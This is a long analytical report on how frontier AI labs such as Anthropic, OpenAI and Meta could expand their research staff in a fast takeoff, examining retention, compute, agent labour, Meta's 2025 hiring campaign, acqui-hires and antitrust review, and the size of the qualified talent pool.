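Based on the retention figures, departures add about a tenth to the number of people Anthropic has to hire. They add more at OpenAI, which would need about 4,400 hires to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people in nine months while losing 18% a year. That is a quarter more than the net increase of 3,500.

Some of Anthropic's growth has come from hiring engineers away from other labs. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's growth therefore overstates how fast labs could grow if they all tried to expand at the same time.

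These retention figures also predate Anthropic's stock market listing, which may make it easier for people to leave. At the end of June 2026, employees and other holders had share options worth about $98 billion on paper, and could already exercise about half of them. According to IBTimes UK, eligible staff may transfer up to 10% of the shares subject to transfer restrictions from the first day of trading, and a further 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Early employees, likely including some of the most experienced researchers, may be able to afford to retire in 2027. Unvested shares and options give them a reason to stay, as does the work itself if they believe a takeoff is near.

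### Whether compute has kept up

Extra researchers contribute less if they have to share the same experiment compute. Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Its average monthly spending therefore more than doubled between two periods whose midpoints are nine months apart. At that rate, spending grows at least 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for staff.

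The 2.5 is only a lower limit, and a dollar has been buying more computing, so compute per employee has probably gone up. An increase in compute per researcher is less certain, because Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year and serving those customers must have taken much of the new capacity.

OpenAI has more direct evidence. In August 2026, its number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. OpenAI links this to the use of coding agents but notes that its compute had also grown significantly. Part of the increase could also come from running smaller experiments. Still, the record high suggests that staff growth has not made OpenAI's researchers wait longer for chips.

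Anthropic also spent more than twice as much on computing as on personnel in the first half of 2026. Its personnel costs for those six months were about $3.1 billion, based on the totals of about $4.8 billion for the first nine months and $1.7 billion for the third quarter reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026).

### Moving people who already work there

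A lab can also expand its research workforce by transferring staff from other teams. Someone who moves from a product team doesn't have to give notice or wait for a visa, and already knows the company's tools and much of its code. Suppose that 1,000 of Anthropic's 3,000 technical employees do research. Moving a tenth of the other 2,000 into research would add 200 people, or 20%, within weeks. Ordinary growth would take a little over two months to add as many, and they would all be new to the company.

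Anthropic employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025, according to Financial Express. We can't tell from that increase how many people moved, or how many of them went into research. Anthropic is also developing a system to identify jobs that AI is disrupting, so that it can move the people in those jobs to other roles.

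Agents can free people for research without any formal transfer. The OpenAI team that stopped holding support sessions for researchers wanted to spend the time on other improvements to its systems. Staff outside Anthropic's technical departments have begun writing their own software. One sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours, work that might once have gone to an engineer.

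Transfers can add only so much, however. Product engineers are mostly good at building software, which is also what agents do best, and few will have practised choosing experiments. They could be more useful checking what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people review about 50, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A few hundred reassigned engineers could review many more, though this would do more to make research safer than to make it faster.

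Each engineer moved to research also leaves a gap in the business that pays for the lab's compute. A company would therefore find it easier to lend engineers to research for six months than to lose them permanently, and six months might be enough in a fast takeoff.

### Hiring while agents do more of the work

The labs' agent labour has grown much faster than their staff. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio reached 5.7 by November. It nearly doubled in about three months, while OpenAI's headcount has taken about ten months to double.

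Anthropic's figures look higher still. In August 2026 its agents worked about six hours for every hour its employees worked, and 19 hours for every employee hour in its research organizations. These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as an agent at work, so they don't show that Anthropic was six times as far ahead as OpenAI. Anthropic has also stated that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. Running day and night, they would work about 5 million hours a week, compared with about 212,000 for its 5,300 employees at 40 hours each. That ratio of about 24 to one is four times the published company-wide figure. The published figure covers only agents that employees direct, which may explain the difference.

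These ratios don't measure how many researchers the agents replace. The survey of OpenAI's research staff implied that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them. If so, the agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a researcher for each person. Since the agents do 5.7 days of work for each day a person works, a day of agent work is worth roughly an eighth of a day of a person's work.

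Use also varies widely around the average. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. People run out of time to read what agents produce long before they run out of agents. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's researchers estimated that an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours a week, about two and a half times the 168 hours in a week, to read everything their interactive sessions with Claude produced.

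The labs are still hiring technical staff, which suggests that agents are not simply replacing people, though some managers have cut back. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers reported hiring less because of AI. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern, and the site expected human internships at OpenAI to be scarce.

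Anthropic's technical workforce grew about 2.5-fold in a year, even as its engineers produced far more code. In the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it has "hired less per dollar of revenue than an earlier generation of large tech companies". That is true, but it shows less restraint in hiring than it seems to, since revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year mainly because revenue grew so fast. So far, agents have reduced the labs' demand for beginners, but the labs still want more experienced people.

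Anthropic still presents its size as a choice. It repeated in its S-1 that talent density matters more than headcount, and described competition for qualified staff as exceptionally intense, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez.

Anthropic has enough money to hire faster. At the third quarter's average, an employee costs about $1.3 million a year, including shares and payroll taxes. Another 1,000 would cost $1.3 billion a year, about 1% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June. Paying recruits much more than existing staff is harder. Doubling the pay of 1,000 recruits would add another $1.3 billion a year, and if Anthropic then had to match that for its 5,300 current employees, it would pay almost $7 billion more. Amodei said he didn't match Meta's offers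 in 2025 because doing so would have been unfair to existing staff.

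## Meta's attempt to buy a research team in 2025

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a company can use money to assemble a frontier research team in months. Early that year, Meta had compute, thousands of AI staff and its own Llama models, but it was falling behind. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired researchers away from the leading labs and put them in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

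### From the first call to the first model

| Date | Event | Months after founding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Zuckerberg approaches Alexandr Wang | 2–3 before |
| Mid-June 2025 | Meta agrees to buy 49% of Scale AI, and Wang joins Meta | Under 1 before |
| 30 June 2025 | Zuckerberg announces the lab | 0 |
| August 2025 | Meta reorganizes the lab and freezes hiring | Under 2 |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in the lab | Almost 4 |
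| March 2026 | Meta sets up a second AI engineering unit | 8–9 |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark, the lab's first model | 9 |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 ranks third on an independent index | 14 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | 15 |

Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. According to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), he had never led the training of a frontier model, but two days after a 44-minute call he sent Zuckerberg a memo on how he would fix Meta's AI work. In an interview published as Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang recalls that the deal took five or six weeks from the first call. *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the price as $14.3 billion. Meta took a minority stake to avoid the regulatory risk of a full purchase, according to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *Meta invests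 $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025).

Zuckerberg announced the new lab in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. The memo listed 11 recruits besides Wang and his co-leader Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub (eWeek, *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*). Seven of the 11 came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the startup Sesame. By August, when the Wall Street Journal reported the hiring freeze, Meta had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers. Anthropic's total staff now grows by more than that in a week.

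The lab also took over the Llama teams, the AI product teams and Meta's older research group, FAIR, so by August Wang oversaw thousands of people, Fortune reported. In October he cut about 600 of those jobs, roughly ten times the number of people Meta had recruited to the lab by August (about 50). The cuts were mostly in FAIR, product and infrastructure, and spared the group that held the new recruits. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

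Staff felt "whiplashed" as Zuckerberg and Wang rebuilt the team, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). Two recruits returned to OpenAI within about a month of joining Meta. In March 2026, Meta created a separate engineering unit under another executive to work alongside Wang's lab, which many observers saw as a hedge against the lab failing, according to Fortune (2026).

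### What Meta offered

The most famous figure, a $100 million signing bonus, came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. He said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had made such offers to his staff and that none of his best people had accepted. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers, so Altman was at least partly wrong, as Fortune pointed out. Lucas Beyer, another OpenAI researcher who moved to Meta that summer, publicly denied receiving a $100 million bonus. Altman also had an interest in making Meta's offers look extravagant. The figure still spread, and publications including Transformer wrote that Meta had reportedly offered such bonuses.

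Press reports about particular people are more specific, though they rely on unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down roughly half that. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta some months later, on terms that are not public.

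According to Exame, the $14.3 billion Meta spent on Scale bought a share of the company, funded its business and gave existing shareholders cash. It therefore doesn't belong on this list, although it is sometimes treated as the price of hiring Wang.

Deitke's reported package comes to about $62 million a year, nearly 50 times what the average Anthropic employee costs. Meta surely didn't pay that much to 50 recruits, but if it had, the bill would have been about $3.1 billion a year. That is a little over 2% of the $130 billion to $145 billion Meta expects in capital spending in 2026. A researcher paid $62 million would cover the cost by making that spending 0.05% more productive. The comparison is loose, because the spending covers the whole company, but it shows why a lab with huge data centers might pay salaries that would otherwise look absurd.

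### How far the models caught up

Muse Spark came out a little over nine months after Meta founded the lab, and about a year after Zuckerberg first approached Wang. Much of that time went into steps that have to happen in order. Wang said in an interview that a frontier model takes many months because a lab has to build the software, prepare the data, pre-train the model and then post-train it. Zuckerberg recalled in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) that at the end of 2025, when the lab was six months old, Meta was about to commit between $100 billion and $200 billion to infrastructure and "we haven't seen the models yet".

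The first model was good but did not lead the field. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) called it competitive in reasoning, perception and health, but acknowledged gaps in coding and long agent tasks. In April 2026, Meta was therefore still behind in the abilities that would matter most for automating AI research in a takeoff.

Later versions of Muse Spark closed most of the gap. By September, Meta had released four Muse Spark models in five months. The fourth, version 1.3, ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Artificial Analysis tested a version that was available only to Meta's partners.

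In October, Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* listed these scores on the same index:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 |

Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis must have changed its scale after that, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored at least 62 in September and 53 in October. The scale seems to have changed again by November, when Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44. The lower scores therefore don't mean that Meta's models got worse. Only a model's rank can be compared between months, and Meta ranked close to the front from September onwards.

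Meta therefore had a competitive model within a year, but it took 14 months to get near the top of an independent ranking. Benchmarks are also weak evidence of how well a lab would automate its own research, and Meta has not published figures on this comparable to those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much of the recovery came from hiring

The best evidence that the new hires mattered is a comparison with Meta's earlier work. Meta already had plenty of compute when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but the Llama 4 models disappointed. A year later, Meta said its new methods could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. Buying more chips can't produce that kind of gain, which has to come from the better model design, training methods and data that researchers contribute.

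There are reasons to discount the tenfold figure. Meta extrapolated it from small models and chose a weak predecessor for the comparison. The whole field also made progress that year, and Meta's existing staff could have learned some of it from published papers. But that team had fallen behind before 2025 despite having access to published papers.

Meta assembled its research team in nine months by hiring people who had developed their skills over years at other companies. According to the biographies in Zuckerberg's memo, several of the recruits had helped to build OpenAI's reasoning models, and another had led pre-training for Google's Gemini. Meta's spending shortened the time it needed to hire such researchers, but not the time it takes to train them.

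Meta could also give the researchers it hired far more resources than most employers could. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. Exame, citing Fortune, reports that the core model group has fewer than 200 people, and probably closer to 100, but depends on a much larger organization for engineering, infrastructure and products. A startup that had hired the same people without those resources would probably have achieved much less.

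The core group is small, however. Wang says he deliberately keeps the team under 200, and compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds account for most of the value. Zuckerberg went further in June 2026, arguing that AI progress could need only a dozen or so researchers, not hundreds or thousands, according to Sina's *扎克伯格：推动AI进步不需千人规模，十余名尖端人才就够了* (2026). That argument is easier for him to make because he employs thousands of other people around such a group.

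NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* quotes Wang as saying it was "not clear at all that it was going to work". *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". One success doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed. On balance, the hiring probably made Meta's recovery possible, and the company's compute and existing organization made it fast.

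Nine months is a poor estimate of how long another lab would need to benefit from new researchers. Meta rebuilt its training software from scratch and then had to train a model with it. A lab with working software could put an experienced recruit on an existing project and get some benefit much sooner. On the other hand, Meta was catching up, and its recruits already knew methods that had worked elsewhere. A lab ahead of its rivals in a fast takeoff has much less to learn from their staff.

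### One lab's gain and the field's total

When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, the total number of AI researchers stays the same. Recruitment between labs therefore adds almost nothing directly to the field's overall rate of progress, and may slow it slightly while people settle in. If 50 researchers change labs and each ramps up steadily over six months, each loses the equivalent of three months' work, and the field loses about 12 years of research labour.

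Hiring a few top researchers can make a large difference to a lab. Tom Davidson guesses that only a few dozen people drive the biggest innovations. If there are 50 of them, and a lab that is behind has five, hiring five more would double its number of top researchers, while the world would still have 50. The labs they leave may be barely affected if each loses one, but a lab may suffer badly if all five worked on the same project there.

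When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Meta, OpenAI loses their labour, but both labs can then use much of their knowledge. OpenAI keeps the code, the results and the colleagues who understand them, while Meta gains someone who remembers which approaches failed. Recruits can't lawfully bring confidential documents, but they can steer their new team away from months of wasted experiments. A transfer can therefore speed up the field slightly by helping a second lab make good use of compute that it had been using badly. Meta was an unusually favourable case because it had a great deal of compute and a weak model.

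The gain also lasts only as long as people stay. Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, after delaying his departure until the company had launched its Muse assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz, who had gone from OpenAI to Thinking Machines and back to OpenAI. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes him as the latest of several leading researchers to move between rival labs. A security team that Meta recruited from the startup Virtue AI in June 2026 was gone after about four months, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*.

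Meta also made its offers when some rivals chose not to match them. If several labs decided at once that a shortage of human researchers was slowing their progress, each would raise pay both to keep its own researchers and to attract others. Salaries would then rise much faster than any lab's research workforce, unless the higher pay drew in capable people from outside the frontier labs.

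## Acquiring a company for its researchers

AI startups employ many of the capable people outside the frontier labs, and a lab can recruit a whole group of them at once through an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. The best-known recent acqui-hires, such as Meta's investment in Scale AI, were not full purchases.

### Buying a company or hiring its team

In an ordinary acqui-hire, the buyer purchases the startup and keeps the people it wants. According to the venture investor Heavybit, most of the money in these deals went to founders as retention packages. Some employees got jobs, and investors got back somewhere between nothing and what they had put in.

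In the newer form, often called a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer pays for a non-exclusive licence to the startup's technology and offers jobs to its founders and core team. The startup remains a separate company but keeps few of the people who built it.

The newer approach, licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff, is faster than buying the company, mainly because of antitrust law. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* explains that US agencies review most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million before they close. The first waiting period is usually 30 days, but a closer investigation can take many months. Companies have generally treated a licence and job offers as exempt from this review, so the staff can start almost as soon as they accept.

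Besides being fast, hiring a startup's researchers without buying the company lets a lab avoid taking on assets it doesn't want. Microsoft told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it had no reason to buy the startup Inflection outright, because it had its own chatbot and didn't want Inflection's chatbot, users or trademark. A lab short of researchers would probably reason the same way.

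The licence fee gives the startup money to pay its investors. Inflection's investors were due $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Employees who don't get an offer can do much worse. When Google hired the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, recent employees at first got nothing, according to Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days. Cognition sped up the vesting of employees' shares and waived their "cliffs", the minimum time they must work before owning any, AIwire (2025) reports. Startup employees who remember Windsurf may demand protection in advance, which would make later deals slower or more expensive.

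### Four deals from 2024 and 2025

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). About $620 million was for the licence and roughly $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. An insider cited in Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* put the full cost at more than $1 billion.

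The Inflection team went to work on Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and a redesigned consumer version came out in October 2024. Microsoft did not release its first large in-house models until August 2025, 17 months after the deal, and they were weaker than competitors' models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. Microsoft had less need than Meta to hurry because it could use OpenAI's models. Its rights to them run until 2032, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*.

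Suleyman gave up direct control of Copilot in March 2026 to concentrate on building models. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) still described him as head of Microsoft AI that June. By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the company's superintelligence team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). It is unclear how many of the other Inflection hires have stayed at Microsoft.

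In June 2024, Amazon made a deal with Adept, a startup building agents that operate ordinary software. Amazon licensed Adept's models and data and hired its founders and about two-thirds of its staff, according to the newsletter *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*. FastAIJobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* lists a price of about $25 million plus hiring bonuses, but that figure is unconfirmed. Adept's chief executive, David Luan, set up a research lab for Amazon in San Francisco, and in March 2025 it released Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser. Luan left Amazon in early 2026.

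In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google, where they had worked until 2021, and reportedly brought about 30 of the company's 130 employees with them. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most language models, and Google made him a technical leader of its Gemini models. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model that December. Shazeer was still helping lead Gemini more than a year after the deal.

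Google reached an agreement with Windsurf in July 2025, after OpenAI's reported $3 billion attempt to buy the company collapsed. Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with a co-founder and several researchers, according to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*. About 40 people moved with Mohan, according to FastAIJobs. Mohan was still at Google in November 2025, when it released Antigravity, a coding tool his group worked on. It is too early to judge how many of the group will stay for long.

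| Deal | Date | First product | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | Redesigned Copilot, October 2024 | 6 |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Nova Act, March 2025 | 9 |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Gemini 2.0, December 2024 | 4 |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | Antigravity, November 2025 | 4 |

These dates only roughly show when each team became useful, because people contribute to a product before its release and a company may hold back a finished product for commercial reasons. The two four-month figures make integration look especially quick. Google's existing staff had been working on Gemini 2.0 before Shazeer returned, and would surely have released it without him. The Windsurf team built the same kind of tool it had made before, with a licence to its earlier technology, so it had less to learn than a group joining Google's model research.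 Inflection's figure rises from six months to 17 if we count to the first large in-house model instead of the new Copilot.

The prices are also hard to compare, because much of the money went to investors and the payments also bought technology. Dividing each payment by the approximate number of people who moved gives $9 million per person for Inflection, $60 million for Windsurf and $90 million for Character.AI. Even at Inflection's price, the lowest of the three, a lab could acquire only 14 people before passing the $133.9 million threshold for antitrust review.

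### How competition authorities have responded

The CMA opened its formal inquiry into the Inflection deal on 16 July 2024, almost four months after Microsoft announced the hires. Microsoft argued that it had simply recruited people, because each employee had decided individually whether to accept, the offers did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere.

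In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even without other assets. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date so quickly that the people developing it are the core of the business. The CMA still cleared the deal on 4 September because Inflection had few users and its competitors did not see it as much of a threat. A lab that hired most of a strong rival's researchers could not count on the same result.

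US officials have so far mostly issued warnings about acqui-hires. In January 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might publish guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). Another commissioner, Mark Meador, was concerned that firms might hire people mainly to keep them from rivals. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called acqui-hires a "red flag", and several senators described them as "de facto mergers". The European Commission has encouraged member states to refer deals that would otherwise escape review.

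US agencies can challenge a deal even if the companies did not have to report it, as Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* points out. US merger law covers purchases of assets, and the legal scholar David Wong argues that a startup's human capital may be one such asset. If courts agreed, the agencies would have a stronger case. But when the news site TensorFeed reviewed deals of this kind in 2026, neither the FTC nor the European Commission had blocked one. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* notes that the Democrats' gains in Congress that November could bring hearings, although Congress cannot order the agencies to challenge a particular deal.

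In a fast takeoff, a legal challenge after the deal might come too late to matter. The researchers could have worked at the lab for a year before a court ruled, and no remedy could undo their contributions. A rule requiring labs to report such deals and wait for approval would be a much greater obstacle, because even a short review would use up part of the time in which the new researchers could help.

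### Deals in 2026

Some of the 2026 deals also seem to have been made mainly to hire people. In January, Google DeepMind hired the chief executive and seven engineers from Hume AI, which develops expressive voice models, according to FastAIJobs. TensorFeed describes similar licence-and-hire deals between Google and Contextual AI, whose software answers questions from a company's own documents, and between Meta and Dreamer, which worked on AI agents. These groups have relevant skills, but adding eight people hardly changes the size of Google's research workforce.

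Anthropic bought Stainless outright. Stainless makes software that produces the code libraries developers use to connect their programs to services such as Claude. Anthropic was presumably less interested in adding AI researchers than in getting the product and the engineers who understood it.

OpenAI also bought Astral, which makes tools for checking Python code and installing software packages. Coding agents use these tools constantly, so Astral's engineers could make OpenAI's agents more effective, but they specialize in programming tools rather than in choosing AI experiments. Promptfoo, another OpenAI acquisition, tests AI applications for security weaknesses. Its product is useful to OpenAI's business customers, and its staff could help with safety testing, but the deal adds little to the group that designs new models.

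SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI, bought the coding company Cursor. Of these purchases, this one probably added the most to research capacity, because Cursor had trained its own coding models. But Cursor also had a popular product and many paying customers, so counting all of its employees as new researchers would greatly exaggerate the gain.

Engineers from such companies can improve the systems that researchers use. But a lab that lacks people for tasks only humans can do would need to acquire a team that has trained models and decided which experiments to run.

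### What a team could add during a takeoff

The best argument for an acqui-hire is that the people already know how to work together. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, ready to move straight on to Microsoft's products. If the buyer keeps such a team together, it doesn't have to find places for dozens of individual hires, and the team's own leaders can divide up the work. However, the CMA did not measure how productive the team was after the move.

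Some teams also bring compute. Inflection had helped build what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world, and the CMA found that Microsoft gained access to computing clusters through the deal. A team with its own chips can run experiments without taking capacity from the lab's existing researchers, but most startups have far less compute than Inflection had.

An early start may matter even more than teamwork. Suppose a lab agrees a deal in two months, slightly longer than Meta took with Scale, and 50 researchers then start together. Suppose also that they take six months to reach full productivity, the same time as someone hired individually. If the lab instead recruited 50 researchers individually, they would start at month five, as in the earlier example of a single hire.

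| Work done by 50 researchers | By month 6 | By month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired team | 67 months | 350 months |
| Individual recruits | 4 months | 200 months |

At month six, the acquired team has done 16 times as much work as the individual recruits, even without counting any benefit from working well together. But a lab with 1,000 researchers would have done 6,000 researcher-months of work by then, so the team adds only about 1%. By month twelve it adds about 3%. These percentages leave out the time existing staff spend helping the newcomers. A few exceptional people could contribute much more than the same number of typical researchers, as Shazeer may have done at Google, but a lab can't assume every startup has someone like him.

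The teams in these deals were small compared with the labs' normal hiring. Anthropic would add 50 researchers in between ten days and six weeks, based on the rough estimates of its research hiring. Acqui-hires also bring people who don't do research. Inflection's team of 70 included product designers, recruiters and administrators.

To expand a research workforce of 1,000 by 20%, a lab could acquire four teams of 50 researchers. At the prices per person in the Inflection, Windsurf and Character.AI deals, those 200 people would cost between about $2 billion and $18 billion. OpenAI or Anthropic could afford that. Finding four suitable teams would be harder, because few startups have 50 people who have worked on large models, and some founders refuse to sell. In 2025, Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever refused,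 and Meta hired his co-founder Daniel Gross instead.

It is hard to tell whether a takeoff would make more teams available to acquire. Inflection had struggled to attract users, and joining Microsoft gave its staff the money to continue their work. More startups might be in that position if a takeoff sharply raised the cost of competing. But investors might give promising startups enough money to remain independent, and founders who expected AI to become far more valuable would ask for a much higher price.

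Even an experienced team needs time to become productive at a new lab. Shazeer and De Freitas had an advantage because they were returning to a company they knew, although Google's systems must have changed in three years. Newcomers may also have to spend time on existing commitments. Microsoft had to assign some former Inflection staff to provide technical support to their old company during a transition period. Recruits may then leave, as Meta found with those from Virtue AI.

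Rival labs would want the same teams. OpenAI spent months trying to buy Windsurf, but Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and many of its best technical people. If all the labs started bidding at the beginning of a takeoff, the first to make deals would gain a few dozen people each, and the others would have to look for researchers who had never worked together. Acqui-hires can at least bring new people into the frontier labs, whereas recruiting from each other only moves researchers between them.

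## How many people are qualified and how soon they could start

The most useful recruits are people who have helped train a frontier model, but nearly all of them already work at a frontier lab. To expand their combined workforce, labs would have to recruit from other groups. They could start with researchers who publish on machine learning, then turn to strong software engineers, then to scientists from fields such as physics and mathematics. Each group is probably larger than the one before, but its members would have more to learn.

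### People who have worked on frontier training

Estimates of how many people can do frontier research range from a few hundred to about 2,000. The entrepreneur Naveen Rao, quoted in The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future*, thinks "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the most advanced models. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) estimates that about 2,000 people can push the boundaries of language models and advanced AI research.

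Both figures are plausible, though neither comes with an explanation of how it was calculated. If five frontier developers each have a core model group of 100 to 200 people, as Meta does, the total is 500 to 1,000. Including people who have left the labs or who build the supporting systems could bring it closer to 2,000.

Few of the most senior people seem to be available outside the largest labs. The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to identify senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who now work at newer AI companies. It confirmed two at Safe Superintelligence, five to nine at Thinking Machines Lab, four at Discovery Loop, and four or five at Ineffable Intelligence. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, but only a few met the same test. These counts leave out junior staff and anyone whose previous job title FutureSearch couldn't verify, so the true numbers must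 be higher. Still, many of the people it found are founders, who have a strong reason to stay.

### Researchers, engineers and scientists outside the labs

The best-known estimate for the wider field, 50,000 AI researchers, is only partly based on a count. It is an assumption in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy. Epoch AI started from the roughly 20,000 different machine-learning paper authors that the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth had reported in 2019, and raised this to 50,000 as a "ballpark figure" for early 2025.

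A count of authors can be too high because it includes students who helped with a single paper and never wrote another, or too low because it misses people at the labs who no longer publish. Epoch AI needed the figure only to estimate worldwide spending on AI software research. It multiplied 50,000 researchers by a salary of $100,000 to get $5 billion a year, and allowed for a fivefold error either way. At the same salary, that range corresponds to 10,000 to 250,000 researchers.

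If the assumed salary of $100,000 is even roughly right for the wider field, a lab that spends an average of $1.3 million a year on each employee, as Anthropic does, could easily outbid the current employers of most published researchers. Labs haven't hired far more of these researchers, which suggests that labs doubt most of them would be useful or lack the time to find out which ones would be.

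Software engineers are far more numerous. US employers report more than 1.5 million software developers in the government's survey of occupations. The survey doesn't measure how many are good enough for a frontier lab, but even if a lab considered only the best 1%, that would be more than 15,000 people in the United States.

Scientists in other quantitative fields are also plentiful, and many will need to leave academia anyway. US universities award tens of thousands of science and engineering doctorates every year. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that about three-quarters of postdocs, who do research on temporary contracts after a doctorate, got academic jobs in the 1970s. They expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number of biomedical postdocs in the 2000s to get academic jobs.

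If five labs with 1,000 researchers each expanded by 20% at the same time, they would need 1,000 recruits. That is half the higher estimate of how many people can do frontier research, but only 2% of the 50,000 researchers in Epoch AI's figure and less than 0.1% of US software developers. Whether labs face a shortage therefore depends mostly on how much relevant experience a recruit needs to be useful.

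### How many people join the field each year

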